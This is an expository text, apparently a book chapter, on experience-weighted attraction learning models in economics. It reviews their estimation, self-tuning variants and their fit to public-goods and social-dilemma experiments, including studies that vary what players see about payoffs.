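One way to account for extra parameters is to subtract a fixed penalty for each one from the log-likelihood. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) in effect subtracts one point per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is about 3.5 points per parameter for 1,000 choices. With that many choices, three extra parameters would have to improve the log-likelihood by more than 3 points under AIC and more than 10 under BIC.

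The other way is to score the model on a holdout sample. In social dilemmas, keeping whole pairs or groups in the same sample makes the test harder and fairer. If Ana is in the estimation sample and her fixed partner Ben is in the holdout sample, each sample contains one side of the same relationship.

### What the early estimates showed

*Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* estimates φ at between about 0.8 and 1, and δ at around 0.5. Its estimates of ρ range from 0 to φ, which means κ covers its full range from 1 to 0. Attractions therefore behaved like sums of past payoffs in some games and like averages in others. It generally rejects both reinforcement and belief learning in favour of EWA, though belief models did better in some constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

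Camerer and colleagues later counted about 40 data sets on which they and others had estimated EWA. In many cases EWA predicted more accurately than reinforcement and weighted fictitious play, but reinforcement did equally well in games with a mixed equilibrium, in which players should vary their moves unpredictably.

That is a good record for prediction, but when Camerer and colleagues plotted parameter estimates from 20 data sets in their cube of δ, κ and φ, the estimates were scattered throughout it. Those for many of the mixed-equilibrium games clustered near averaged reinforcement, with low δ and low κ. Anyone applying EWA to a new game would therefore have to guess which values to use.

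The main early tests also have little to do with social dilemmas. The 1999 article used constant-sum games, coordination games and the "beauty contest", in which the player whose number is closest to a given fraction of the average wins. The seven games in the later comparison by Camerer and colleagues include no prisoner's dilemma and no linear public-goods game. The closest is the traveller's dilemma, a price-matching game in which two players name prices, both receive the lower one, and the player who named it gets a bonus at the other's expense. Both do better if prices stay high, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other. It isn't a social dilemma in the strict sense, because the best price depends on what the other player names. EWA predicted the held-out choices in this game best, scoring −443 against −465 for weighted fictitious play and −561 for reinforcement. This result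 is a reason to take foregone payoffs seriously when people can undercut one another, but it can't show how people respond when not cooperating is always the better reply.

### Can choices reveal the learning rule?

Researchers can test whether an estimation method identifies the correct learning rule by simulating data from a known rule. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players who followed particular learning rules and applied four econometric methods to their choices. All four had trouble identifying the rule that had generated the data. One reason to expect this is Hopkins's result that reinforcement and belief learning often move players in similar directions.

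Camerer and colleagues reply that EWA estimation generally identifies data from simpler belief or reinforcement players, in many games and at reasonable sample sizes. They cite simulations by Cabrales and Garcia-Fontes and by Salmon. Salmon read the results more harshly, and the follow-up paper, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, describes the typical tests as having little power to reject incorrect models. The two readings concern somewhat different things, since a method may place a player at roughly the right end of the δ scale and still be unable to rule out a rival model.

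The problem also arises outside matrix games. James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of parameters from learning models*, looked for its causes in auctions and in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, in which a person states a price for an item and a random draw decides whether the trade takes place. In that procedure, for all but a handful of parameter combinations, a researcher would wrongly reject the hypothesis that that combination had generated the data. In first-price auctions this happened when parameters were near 1. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, asked which parameters can be identified from choices at all and proposed their own way of writing the general model.

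The prisoner's dilemma may be better for measuring δ than most of the games in these tests, because one round of mutual cooperation moves a reinforcement learner toward cooperation and a belief learner toward defection. But this advantage shrinks once a pair settles into a routine, and the prediction assumes that people care only about their own payoffs.

Collecting other kinds of data also helps. In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter asked players what they expected their opponents to do and paid them under a rule that rewarded honest forecasts. A model that fed these stated beliefs into the choice rule predicted choices far better than either EWA or reinforcement, including how choices changed from one round to the next. The comparison was uneven because the belief model had information that the other two lacked, but the result still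 suggests that weighted averages of past play miss a good deal of what people expect. It doesn't support fictitious play, which also builds its beliefs from past play.

Salmon also collected extra data in an experiment and found support for "rule learning", in which people change their decision rule over time. If so, a single δ for the whole experiment averages over different ways of learning, and even a good estimate may not describe anyone at any particular time.

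### When players differ

Most early studies pooled their players and estimated one set of parameters for everybody. The economist Nathaniel Wilcox showed that this can distort the estimate of δ. According to Camerer and colleagues' summary of a 2003 version of his work, when players differ in all the parameters, pooling them lowers the estimate of δ in games with a mixed equilibrium. This may explain why low values so often fit those games well.

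A made-up population shows how such a bias can arise. Half the players cooperate 80 percent of the time, the other half 20 percent, and nobody learns anything. In the pooled data, a player who has just cooperated is probably from the cooperative half, so she cooperates again 68 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for a player who has just defected. Players therefore appear to be repeating their last choice. A pooled EWA model cannot represent two kinds of people, but it can fit this pattern by reinforcing chosen options more than unchosen ones, which means lowering δ.

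Wilcox's result concerns mixed-equilibrium games, but the same mechanism ought to matter at least as much in social dilemmas, where some people keep contributing and others hardly contribute at all. If players have a δ of 0.7 and pooling reduces the estimate to 0.5, a researcher studying the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 would wrongly conclude that mutual cooperation can sustain itself among them.

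The obvious remedy is to estimate each player separately, as Ho, Wang and Camerer did in the 2008 study. They found that players fell into two groups, neither of which matched traditional reinforcement or belief learning. This is good evidence against the suspicion that intermediate values of δ come only from mixing pure reinforcers with pure belief learners, because in that case the individual estimates should have clustered at the two extremes.

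Estimating each person's parameters separately needs long records, though, and a ten-round public-goods game gives only ten choices per person, hardly enough for five parameters. As a compromise between separate estimation and pooling, Wilcox recommended in 2006 treating each person's parameters as draws from a distribution and estimating that distribution. This greatly reduced the bias compared with pooling, even when the researcher assumed the wrong shape for the distribution.

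### Self-tuning EWA

Critics also objected that EWA had too many parameters, and the scatter of estimates strengthened their objection. Self-tuning EWA addresses this by replacing φ and δ with functions calculated from the player's experience, leaving only λ to estimate. The version published in 2007 also fixes κ at 0 and N(0) at 1. *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2012) gives its formulas.

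The function for φ is a change detector. It compares the other player's latest move with that player's whole record. For each possible move k, let hₖ be the share of rounds so far in which the other player chose it, including the latest round. Let rₖ be 1 for the move just made and 0 for the rest. The surprise index is

S(t) = the sum of (hₖ − rₖ)² over all moves k

and the decay parameter is

φ(t) = 1 − S(t)/2

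When each player has two possible moves, this reduces to φ = 1 − (1 − f)², where f is the share of rounds in which the other player has made the same move as in the latest round. If Ben has cooperated in every round, φ is 1 and Ana keeps all her past experience. If he has split his moves evenly, φ is 0.75. If he cooperates nine times and then defects, f is 0.1 and φ drops to 0.19.

After nine steady rounds, Ana's experience weight has grown to 10. When Ben defects, the drop in φ to 0.19 cuts that weight to 0.19 × 10 + 1 = 2.9. The latest round then makes up 34 percent of her attractions, compared with 9 percent if φ had stayed at 1. Ana largely starts afresh, as a person might after a long-standing partner's sudden betrayal. In games with a mixed equilibrium, where some variation is normal, the index compares the record with a window of several recent rounds, so that ordinary variation doesn't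 register as change.

The 2007 rule sets δ separately for each unchosen option. The weight is 1 if the option would have paid at least as much as the player received, and 0 otherwise. The rule assumes that players notice missed opportunities and ignore the mistakes they avoided. In mixed-equilibrium games, the weight of 1 becomes 1/W, where W is the number of moves that players use in equilibrium.

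Camerer and colleagues describe an earlier version with a simpler rule, δ = φ/W. When the environment changes quickly, φ falls and so does δ, so players tend to stick with their past choices. Camerer and colleagues compare this to an animal freezing in danger. That version also let κ vary, using an index of how concentrated a player's choices were on a few options.

### What self-tuning does in a social dilemma

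In the prisoner's dilemma, the 2007 rule gives defection its full foregone payoff whenever Ana cooperates, because defecting would always have paid more. When she defects, the rule gives cooperation nothing, because cooperating would always have paid less. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the pushes are as follows.

| What happened | Weight on the unchosen move | Push towards cooperating |
|---|---|---|
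| Both cooperate | 1 | −2 |
| Ana cooperates, Ben defects | 1 | −1 |
| Ana defects, Ben cooperates | 0 | −5 |
| Both defect | 0 | −1 |

Every outcome moves the player towards defection. With equal starting attractions and λ = 1, one round of mutual cooperation lowers her probability of cooperating to 0.27, and the probability approaches 0.12 even if both players keep cooperating. The result holds for any prisoner's dilemma without negative payoffs, and subtracting the lowest payoff from every payoff, as Camerer and colleagues do, removes any negative ones.

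The earlier rule does no better. A prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium move, so W is 1 and δ equals φ. Against a partner who cooperates reliably, φ rises to 1, and so does δ. Cooperation stops being the more attractive move once δ reaches 0.6.

In a linear public-goods game, the 2007 rule gives full weight to every contribution smaller than Ana's own and none to any larger one, so it can produce falling contributions. But it can't produce conditional cooperation, because generous partners raise the attractions of only her current contribution and all smaller ones.

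So self-tuning EWA, applied to single moves, can't explain growing cooperation between fixed partners at any value of λ. The original model doesn't rule it out when δ is low. Self-tuning EWA might explain it if the options were whole strategies for a supergame, since a cooperative strategy may then earn the highest payoff.

### How well self-tuning EWA predicts

Camerer and colleagues tested the earlier version on their seven games, scoring its predictions of 4,674 choices by players they had left out of the fitting. The table compares two ways of fitting the parameters. In the first, each game had its own parameters, and the scores are sums over the seven games. In the second, all games shared the same parameters except λ.

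| Model | Parameters | Score, separate parameters | Score, shared parameters | Hit rate, shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning EWA | 1 | −6,853 | −6,852 | 51% |
| EWA | 5 | −6,730 | −7,100 | 49% |
| Reinforcement | 2 | −7,412 | −9,128 | 46% |
| Weighted fictitious play | 2 | −7,331 | −7,935 | 40% |

When each game has its own parameters, ordinary EWA scores 123 points better than self-tuning EWA. When the games must share parameters, it scores 248 points worse. Self-tuning EWA loses nothing from sharing because its only parameter, λ, could still differ between games. Still, the comparison shows that self-tuning EWA's functions can replace game-specific parameters with little loss in score. When the games share parameters, reinforcement has a higher hit rate than fictitious play but a much worse score, because it assigned very high probabilities to some choices that players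 did not make.

Some readers suspected that Camerer and colleagues had tailored the model to these games, since they had tried various functions on them. In 2001 they offered at conferences to analyse any data sent to them by the end of the year, and they received three data sets. The first they analysed was from another beauty contest, where belief learning and ordinary EWA did best, followed by self-tuning EWA. The offer was a fair response to the suspicion, but this game was too similar to one of the original seven to be a hard test. In *Functional EWA*, Camerer, Ho and Chong added three more games and again found that one of the two EWA models generally predicted best, though one kind of reinforcement learning did well in mixed-equilibrium games.

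In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong estimated how much more players would have earned by following each model's advice, and self-tuning EWA added the most. They allowed for the effect of following the advice in one round on later earnings. That correction could decide the result in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner, where the model would advise defecting. Defecting earns 2 more against a cooperator in the current round but may lose far more later if the partner stops cooperating.

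Chmura and colleagues ran a more revealing, independent test, using data from 864 people who played twelve games with two moves per player for 200 rounds, changing partners within groups of eight. All the games had mixed equilibria. Given each person's actual history, self-tuning EWA predicted the next choice better than any rival model. It was one of only two models to beat a forecast based only on how often people chose each move overall, so it did capture changes over time.

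Then they let simulated players learn from one another, and the model predicted real choices badly. The simulated players chose each move about half the time in all twelve games. In the first game, real people in one role chose "up" in 8 percent of rounds, while the simulated players chose it in 50 percent. The model's average squared error was 18 times that of the best model, impulse matching, in which a player shifts towards whichever move would have paid more. Fitting λ separately to each game hardly reduced the error. Chmura and colleagues suspect that the simulated players adapt to an inaccurate history and so create another inaccurate history for the others.

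The two ways of testing a model can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, contrary to what Camerer and colleagues found. But a researcher studying social dilemmas couldn't simply switch to impulse matching. In the published version of that model, players choose at random until they have felt an impulse towards both moves. In a prisoner's dilemma they never feel an impulse towards cooperation, so they would cooperate half the time forever.

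Researchers studying language models have recently also used self-tuning EWA as a stand-in for human players. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) compares it with people and with agents built on two Claude models in a two-player guessing game. The player closer to two thirds of the average wins, which with two players is always the one with the lower number. People guessed 29 on average, with a wide spread, and many chose 0. The EWA players averaged 11, varied little and never chose 0. The best language-model agent came much closer to the human average. But each pair played only once, so EWA had no experience to learn from. Its guesses came from starting attractions set by the cognitive hierarchy model and from a λ that earlier researchers had fitted to guessing games with more players.

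## Fitting EWA to the Isaac and Walker public-goods experiments

The early tests of EWA left out the linear public-goods game. Marco Janssen and T. K. Ahn (2005), in *Learning, signaling and social preferences in a public good game*, fitted the model to that game, using the choices of 278 people in experiments that the economists Mark Isaac and James Walker published in 1988 and, with colleagues, in 1994.

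Plain EWA is at a disadvantage in this test because, at δ = 1, the others' contributions cancel out and a player can't respond to them. Janssen and Ahn kept EWA's updating rules but let players care about other people's earnings and gave them a reason to contribute early in the game. The combined model fitted the data better than learning alone, but it is harder to establish how much of the fit is due to EWA. The numerical examples below follow from the models' equations, except where the text cites a source.

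### The eight treatments

| Published | Players per group | r | Tokens per round | Rounds | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 4 | 0.30 | 62 | 10 | 6 |
| 1988 | 4 | 0.75 | 25 | 10 | 6 |
| 1988 | 10 | 0.30 | 25 | 10 | 6 |
| 1988 | 10 | 0.75 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 1994 | 40 | 0.03 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 1994 | 40 | 0.30 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 1994 | 10 | 0.30 | 100 | 40 | 2 |
| 1994 | 10 | 0.30 | 100 | 60 | 1 |

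All subjects played for cash and had previously taken part in another public-goods game. With the endowments used in the four 1988 treatments, each member of a fully cooperative group earns about 75 payoff units per round, so the treatments differ in the incentive to contribute but hardly at all in the payoff from full cooperation.

Average contributions were higher in larger groups, at higher r and in longer games. But about 70 percent of individual contributions were either nothing or the whole endowment, and people changed their contributions from round to round in different ways. A model of these data therefore has to explain why people in the same position behave so differently, as well as why the average changes.

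### Caring about what others earn

Many players still contributed substantial amounts in the last round, when generosity could no longer influence anyone. Janssen and Ahn concluded that these people cared about more than their own earnings. They therefore replaced the payoffs in EWA with utilities, using a function that they adapted from the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. If Ana earns at least as much as the others do on average, her utility is

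u = (1 − a) × own payoff + a × others' average payoff

and if she earns less than that, it is

u = (1 − b) × own payoff + b × others' average payoff

The weight b can't exceed a, so Ana cares at least as much about the others when she is ahead of them as when she is behind. The formula uses the others' average because players in these experiments could infer the average but not what each person earned.

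If a = b = 0, Ana cares only about her own payoff. If both weights are negative, she is competitive and likes to earn more than the others. If a is positive and b is negative, she is averse to inequality in either direction. If both are positive, she wants the others to do well even when they are ahead of her.

EWA's three equations stay the same, except that the utility of each possible contribution takes the place of its payoff πⱼ(t).

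What this does to Ana's incentives is easy to work out. A contributed token costs her 1 − r and brings each other member r. While she is ahead, it changes her utility by

a × r − (1 − a) × (1 − r) = a − (1 − r)

so contributing is worthwhile if a exceeds 1 − r. When she is behind, the same condition applies to b.

Everyone receives the same amount from the project, so Ana is ahead exactly when she contributes less than the others' average. If r = 0.3, a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, each token she contributes up to that average raises her utility by 0.1 and each token beyond it lowers it by 0.9, so her best choice is to match the average. This makes her a conditional cooperator. Plain EWA could only produce behavior that resembles conditional cooperation. The others' contributions now affect what she learns even at δ = 1.

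### A bonus for contributing early

Fixed social preferences don't explain why contributions fall near the end of a game. In these data, the fall depended more on the number of rounds left than on the number already played. Isaac, Walker and their colleagues had already suggested that this happens because people contribute early to signal that they are willing to cooperate, hoping others will follow, and the signal loses value as the rounds run out.

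Janssen and Ahn turned this idea into a bonus that they added to the attraction of contributing x tokens. In round t of a game with T rounds, it is

bonus = θ × r × x × ((T − t) / T)^η

The parameter θ measures how strongly the player believes that her contributions will raise other people's later ones, and η sets how fast the bonus fades. In a ten-round game with η = 1, the fading factor is 0.9 in round one, 0.5 in round five and 0 in round ten. With η = 3, it is 0.73 in round one and 0.13 in round five.

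Suppose a self-interested player has δ = 1, κ = 0 and θ = 4 in a game with r = 0.3. If we ignore her starting attractions and assume the bonus affects only the current choice, contributing is more attractive as long as 4 × 0.3 times the fading factor exceeds 0.7, the amount she loses by contributing a token. With η = 1, this holds for the first 4 rounds of 10, or the first 24 rounds of 60. Contributions therefore drop later in the longer game, as they did in the data.

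But the drop is built into the formula. Experience never changes θ, so a player whose generosity has met no response for thirty rounds keeps signalling on schedule. The bonus describes a plan, and it accounts for part of the behaviour that a learning model should explain through learning.

Some people seem to have such a plan. In *Strategically Planned Behavior in Public Good Experiments*, people submitted complete strategies, which played against each other in a computer simulation, and could revise them twice. Most of the final strategies contributed everything in the first period, then matched the others' average from the previous period, and stopped cooperating at the end regardless of earlier play. This supports the bonus at the start and end of a game, but the bonus doesn't capture how those strategies responded to other players in between.

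*Unraveling Public Good Games* provides evidence against the idea that people stop signalling because they see the end coming. Its participants expected the same behaviour from others in every period, with no drop at the end. It would be odd for people to stop signalling for this reason without expecting others to do the same.

### What the fits found

Janssen and Ahn fitted four versions of the model: social preferences without learning, learning by self-interested players, social preferences with learning, and all three parts together. They compared the versions by AIC and BIC, and the full model, with eight parameters, performed best.

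That is good evidence for the signalling bonus. On the 2,480 choices from the ten-round games, adding the bonus's two parameters improves BIC only if they raise the log-likelihood by more than about 8 points. The comparison is much weaker evidence for EWA, because it did not include a model with social preferences and signalling but no learning. That model is the most important one to test EWA against, since social preferences can account for the level of contributions and the bonus for their decline.

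The estimates for a single representative player put the decay φ at about 0.85, so a round loses half its weight after a little over four more rounds. Signalling was strong but short-lived in the ten-round games, and weaker but more persistent in the games of 40 and 60 rounds. Janssen and Ahn started their simulated players with little previous experience, which might distort these numbers, because every real player had been in a public-goods game before. Low starting experience lets the first few rounds move attractions a long way.

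They then allowed for several types of player, each with its own parameters, and added types until the improvement in fit no longer justified another. They ended with eight types for the ten-round games and two for the longer ones. The ten-round data come from 248 players and the longer games from only 30, too few to support many types with eight parameters each. The difference in the number of types is therefore not evidence that people in short games are more varied.

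Finally, they estimated the parameters for each player and sorted the players into 16 classes by their social preferences and how they learned. Most players were averse to inequality, and fewer than 10 percent cared only about their own payoff.

That last figure is hard to trust much, because most of these players made only ten choices and the model has eight parameters. Free riding also reveals little about motives. An inequality-averse player may behave exactly like a selfish one. At r = 0.3, keeping everything is the best choice for anyone whose a is below 0.7, so ten rounds of it can't distinguish an egoist from someone who cares about others but not quite enough to contribute.

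### Are these players belief learners?

The estimates of δ lie between about 0.55 and 0.72. In the journal version of the study, Janssen and Ahn (2006) conclude that the players "are belief learners".

The players can loosely be called belief learners, because they gave a good deal of weight to payoffs they had missed. Strictly, belief learning requires δ = 1 and κ = 0. In a public-goods game, a δ of 0.72 leads to quite different behaviour from a δ of 1.

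In the treatment with ten players, r = 0.3 and 25 tokens, if everyone contributes 10 tokens, Ana earns 45. She would have earned 52 by keeping all of hers. The table shows the amount EWA credits to each option, before division by N, if she cares only about money.

| δ | Contributing 10 (her choice) | Keeping everything | Lead of contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 0.55 | 45 | 28.6 | 16.4 |
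| 0.72 | 45 | 37.4 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 45 | 52 | −7 |

At both ends of the estimated range, contributing becomes more attractive relative to free riding, as it does for a reinforcement learner. Ana learns what a belief learner would learn from this round, that she should have kept her tokens, only when δ is above 0.87. Subtracting the lowest possible payoff before fitting lowers that threshold only slightly, to 0.84. Social preferences raise the threshold. With a = 0.5, keeping everything is worth only 47 to her, so δ would have to exceed 0.96.

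Pooling data from different people can bias the estimate of δ downwards, so the typical player's δ may be higher than the pooled estimate. It would have to be much higher to change the result in this example.

The players' choices can't show whether they formed beliefs at all, and studies that asked participants about their beliefs have had mixed results. Participants in *Unraveling Public Good Games* hardly updated their beliefs, whereas those in Fischbacher and Gächter's study adjusted their expectations to what others had contributed. It would be safer to say that Janssen and Ahn's players partly take foregone payoffs into account.

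### A rival with a shorter list of options

In the 100-token treatments, an EWA player updates 101 attractions after every round. Arifovic and Ledyard (2011), in *A behavioral model for mechanism design*, argued that EWA and other behavioural models designed for games with few strategies give little guidance when there are many. They proposed individual evolutionary learning, in which a player considers only a limited set of remembered actions.

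Arifovic and Ledyard (2012), in *Individual evolutionary learning, other-regarding preferences, and the voluntary contributions mechanism*, then combined this learning rule with social preferences and applied it to public-goods games. Boosey (2013) extended the model to networks, where people share a public good only with their neighbours, and set out each step. In Boosey's simulations, each player has a list of 50 possible contributions, which are random at first. After every round the player revises the list and chooses from it:

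1. Each contribution on the list has a 3.3 percent chance of giving way to a new one, drawn at random around the old value.
2. For each place on the list, the player compares two remembered contributions and keeps the one that would have brought more utility in the last round.
3. The player picks the next contribution from the list, with probabilities proportional to those same utilities.

In EWA's terms, these players give full weight to foregone utilities and evaluate every option using only the last round. Earlier rounds still affect their choices through the list, where contributions that keep doing well take up more and more places.

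This makes contributions fall quickly. Suppose a self-interested player's list starts with contributions spread evenly between 0 and 10 tokens. The lower contribution wins every comparison, so, leaving aside steps 1 and 3, the average on the list falls from 5 tokens to 3.3 after one round, 2 after two and 1.1 after three. Players who want to match the average then lower their contributions in response.

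The utility function resembles the one in Janssen and Ahn's model:

u = own payoff + β × group's average payoff − γ × shortfall

where the shortfall is how far the player's payoff is below the group's average, if it is below at all. Boosey's conditions for an ordinary group of n players reduce to a simple rule. A player whose β is below n(1 − r)/(nr − 1) always does best by contributing nothing. One whose β exceeds that cutoff by more than γ(n − 1)/(nr − 1) does best by contributing everything. Anyone in between wants to match the others. The same person can therefore be a free rider in one game and a conditional cooperator in another, which is why Arifovic and Ledyard treat conditional cooperation as a behaviour that emerges from the situation and not as a type of person.

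The two utility functions give different results in the Isaac and Walker treatments, even though they look interchangeable. The table shows how strongly a player must care about others before contributing anything is worthwhile.

| Players | r | Minimum a, weight on others' average | Minimum β, weight on group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
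| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 194 |

With β, contributing becomes easier to justify as the group grows, which fits the higher contributions in larger groups. With a, group size makes no difference, so Janssen and Ahn need another explanation for those contributions. The two parameters differ in this way only because Arifovic and Ledyard include the player's own payoff in the average and Janssen and Ahn do not.

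Arifovic and Ledyard report that their simulated data resemble the results of various experiments. They also account for the "restart effect", in which contributions jump back up when the experimenter begins a second run of rounds. Plain EWA does not easily reproduce this effect, because the attractions that lowered contributions in the first run carry over into the second. Janssen and Ahn's bonus could produce a jump, since the round count starts over in a new run.

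### Can a flexible utility make any learning rule fit?

A good fit is weaker evidence for EWA when the modeller can also choose what players care about. The weights a and b can make a simulated player a free rider, a full contributor or a conditional cooperator, which covers most of what people do in this game. Learning might then add very little to the fit.

Cooper and Stockman (2002), in *Fairness and learning*, tested this more directly with an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. They used a step-level game, in which the group gets the public good only if contributions reach a threshold. Neither fairness nor learning explained the results by itself, and a model that combined them fitted significantly better. But the game isn't quite a social dilemma, because a player whose contribution gets the group over the threshold usually gains by making it. This gives people something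 to learn that the linear game doesn't offer.

In the linear game the worry is more serious, and it extends to the choice rule. Take self-interested belief learners with λ = 0.1, who don't care about anyone else, and let their attractions settle. In the four treatments of 1988 they contribute the following shares of their endowments:

| | r = 0.30 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 players | 21% | 44% |
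| 10 players | 35% | 48% |

The simulated players' contributions rise with r and with group size, as real people's did, but not for social reasons. The players make random errors, and they make larger ones when errors lower their payoff less. Contributing everything lowers a player's payoff by 43 units in the treatment with 62 tokens but by only 2.5 in the one with 10 tokens. The group-size effect appears because Isaac and Walker gave people in larger groups fewer tokens.

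This model does not reproduce individual choices. In the treatment with 10 players and r = 0.75, the simulated players contribute nothing or everything only 18 percent of the time, whereas about 70 percent of the real contributions were at one of these extremes. Wunder, Suri and Watts (2013), in *Empirical Agent Based Models of Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, found the same problem in data from over 150 people in almost a hundred games. A deterministic model with three parameters predicted average contributions extremely well but failed to predict how individual contributions were distributed, so matching the average is too easy to be good evidence for a model.

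Even with individual choices, a and λ can partly trade off. Suppose a player with δ = 1 has a = 0.2 and λ = 1, and contributes less than the others. At r = 0.3, each token she contributes lowers her utility by 0.5. A selfish player with λ = 0.71 has almost the same choice probabilities in that range, because each token lowers his utility by 0.7 but he responds less sharply to the loss. Their choice probabilities would differ at r = 0.75, where the products of λ and the loss per token are 0.05 and 0.18. But each player in the Isaac and Walker data faced only one value of r, so we can't separate generosity from noise in this way.

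The remedy is to hold people's preferences fixed and change the game. Boosey did this with 85 students at Caltech, who played ten-round games in various groups and networks. With r = 2/3 in groups of three, the free-riding cutoff for β is 1, and with r = 0.4 in groups of five it is 3. Anyone who free rides in the smaller group should therefore also free ride in the larger one. Many students did not follow this pattern. Boosey cautions that the sample was small and the method for classifying players crude, but the result at least shows that a social utility function can fail to predict behaviour in a second game.

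The version with learning did better. In groups made up only of conditional cooperators, any common contribution is an equilibrium, so preferences alone give no reason to expect a decline. Contributions nevertheless fell below half the endowment, both among the students and in the simulations. Boosey conjectures that the learning process pulls contributions down. If so, learning would explain a decline that preferences alone do not, and EWA with social preferences could also be tested as an explanation.

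Another way to limit the flexibility is to measure preferences before making predictions. Wolff (2025) took people's conditional contributions, meaning how much they would give for each level of giving by others, and calculated the resulting equilibria. These predicted average behaviour in new one-shot public-goods games fairly well, and did better when players could see one another's conditional contributions. A one-shot game involves no learning, so this tests the preferences separately from the learning rule. If preferences were measured first, researchers could not adjust a and b to compensate for a poor learning rule, and an estimate of δ from later repeated play would be more informative than the one from the Isaac and Walker data. Janssen and Ahn concluded that "a powerful method of model selection" for such experiments was still lacking.

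## Why contributions fall: experiments that vary what players see

A flexible enough utility function can fit falling contributions whether people are learning or reacting to one another. Later experimenters therefore controlled what players saw after each round, because players can learn from their own earnings only if they see them, and can react to what others gave only if they see that too.

Economists call these two explanations "confused learners" and "conditional cooperators". In EWA, a confused learner is roughly a selfish player with a low δ, who reacts mainly to the payoffs she received. A conditional cooperator looks more like a belief learner who also cares about other people. The worked examples follow from the equations, except where the text cites a source.

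### A public-goods game in disguise

*Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, 2015) compares players who had different amounts of information. *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment in detail. The 236 participants received 40 coins per round and played in groups of four that changed every round. In some series of 20 rounds r was 0.4, and in others it was 1.6, which made contributing everything best for the player as well as for the group.

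In the "black box" treatment, people didn't know they were in a group. They could keep their coins or put some into a virtual box. They were told that the box returned an amount that depended on their input and on chance, but the "chance" part was the other people's contributions. In the standard treatment, players knew the rules and saw what their group had contributed. The enhanced treatment also showed them what each groupmate had earned.

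The 2015 study compared three rules. Under the first, a player adjusts her contribution in whatever direction raises her own income. Under the second, she also counts her groupmates' income. Under the third, she moves towards what her groupmates gave. The first rule fitted best, and any concern for others' income looked more hostile than generous. Players responded to others' contributions in the standard treatment but not in the enhanced one. This difference is hard to explain by conditional cooperation, because a player who understands the game could have worked out the extra information herself.

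This supports using players' own earnings as the payoffs in EWA, perhaps with a small negative weight on other people's earnings. Janssen and Ahn, however, had classified most of their players as averse to inequality. Burton-Chellew told Narain in *Confusion about money* that the results do not necessarily mean that people are selfish in general.

### How the directional rule differs from EWA

The winning rule is directional, and no setting of EWA's parameters reproduces it. Suppose Ana has 20 tokens, r = 0.4, and the others give 30 in total each round. She gives 5 and earns 29, then gives 10 and earns 26. Under the directional rule, she then lowers her contribution, perhaps to less than 5, because raising it reduced her earnings.

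An EWA player with δ = 0, φ = 0.9, κ = 0 and equal starting attractions ends up almost indifferent between contributing 5 and 10, because the older payoff of 29 has decayed to 26.1. Both options now have higher attractions than every contribution she hasn't tried, including zero. EWA treats contributions as separate options, so she can't infer from the second round that giving even less might be better. At δ = 1, giving nothing would have the highest attraction after either round.

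So the study tests one idea behind a low δ, that received payoffs drive change, but it doesn't estimate δ.

Nax and colleagues found the directional pattern in the black box. After people raised their contribution, their next change averaged −6.5 coins if their payoff had fallen and −1.6 if it hadn't. After they cut their contribution, the next change averaged +5.5 coins if their payoff had fallen and +2.5 if it hadn't. These averages exclude people who kept their contribution the same.

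Part of this pattern may have nothing to do with learning. A large increase is more likely than a small one to lower the payoff, and it leaves more room to come back down. The regression controlled for the direction of the first change but not for its size. When players knew the rules, the pattern was statistically significant only after an increase.

People in the black box also changed their contribution in 72 percent of the rounds analysed. An EWA player with δ = 0 tends to repeat her last choice, since every positive payoff reinforces it. She would need a low λ to change that often.

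### Why group size matters

In a large group, other people's contributions can hide the cost of one's own. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, measured this with a quantity they call influence, the share of a player's possible payoff range that she controls herself. For n players and r below 1, it is

influence = (1 − r) / [(1 − r) + r × (n − 1)]

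In the black-box condition, 216 people played with three combinations of n and r. The next table compares the results with EWA's predictions after a single round. The predictions assume that players give either 20 tokens or nothing, that half start with each, and that the other group members give 10 on average, with φ = 0.9, κ = 0, N(0) = 1, λ = 0.1 and equal starting attractions.

| Game | Influence | EWA, share giving next, δ = 0 | The same, δ = 1 | Real contributions in round 16 |
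|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, r = 0.4 | 43% | 44% | 35% | 15% |
| 3 players, r = 0.8 | 11% | 49% | 45% | about half |
| 12 players, r = 0.4 | 12% | 49% | 35% | about half |

In a black-box experiment, players can't calculate foregone payoffs. Unless the modeller assumes that players imagine these payoffs, EWA treats everyone as if δ, the weight on foregone payoffs, were 0. It then predicts a clear decline only in the first game, which is what happened. If players could see their foregone payoffs and gave them full weight, contributions would fall faster, and group size would make no difference because the others' contributions cancel out.

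People learned slowly in the two harder games. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) repeated these games with computer players that contributed at random. After 40 rounds, people put in 6.2 and 5.4 of their 20 coins, compared with 9.4 and 9.7 after 16 rounds.

The 2021 study then looked at 237 published games with 17,940 participants, who normally knew the rules. Contributions started at 49 percent of the endowment and fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster where influence was greater, that is, in smaller groups and at lower r. Selfish players with δ = 1 would respond to r but not to group size, so the faster decline in smaller groups suggests a δ below 1.

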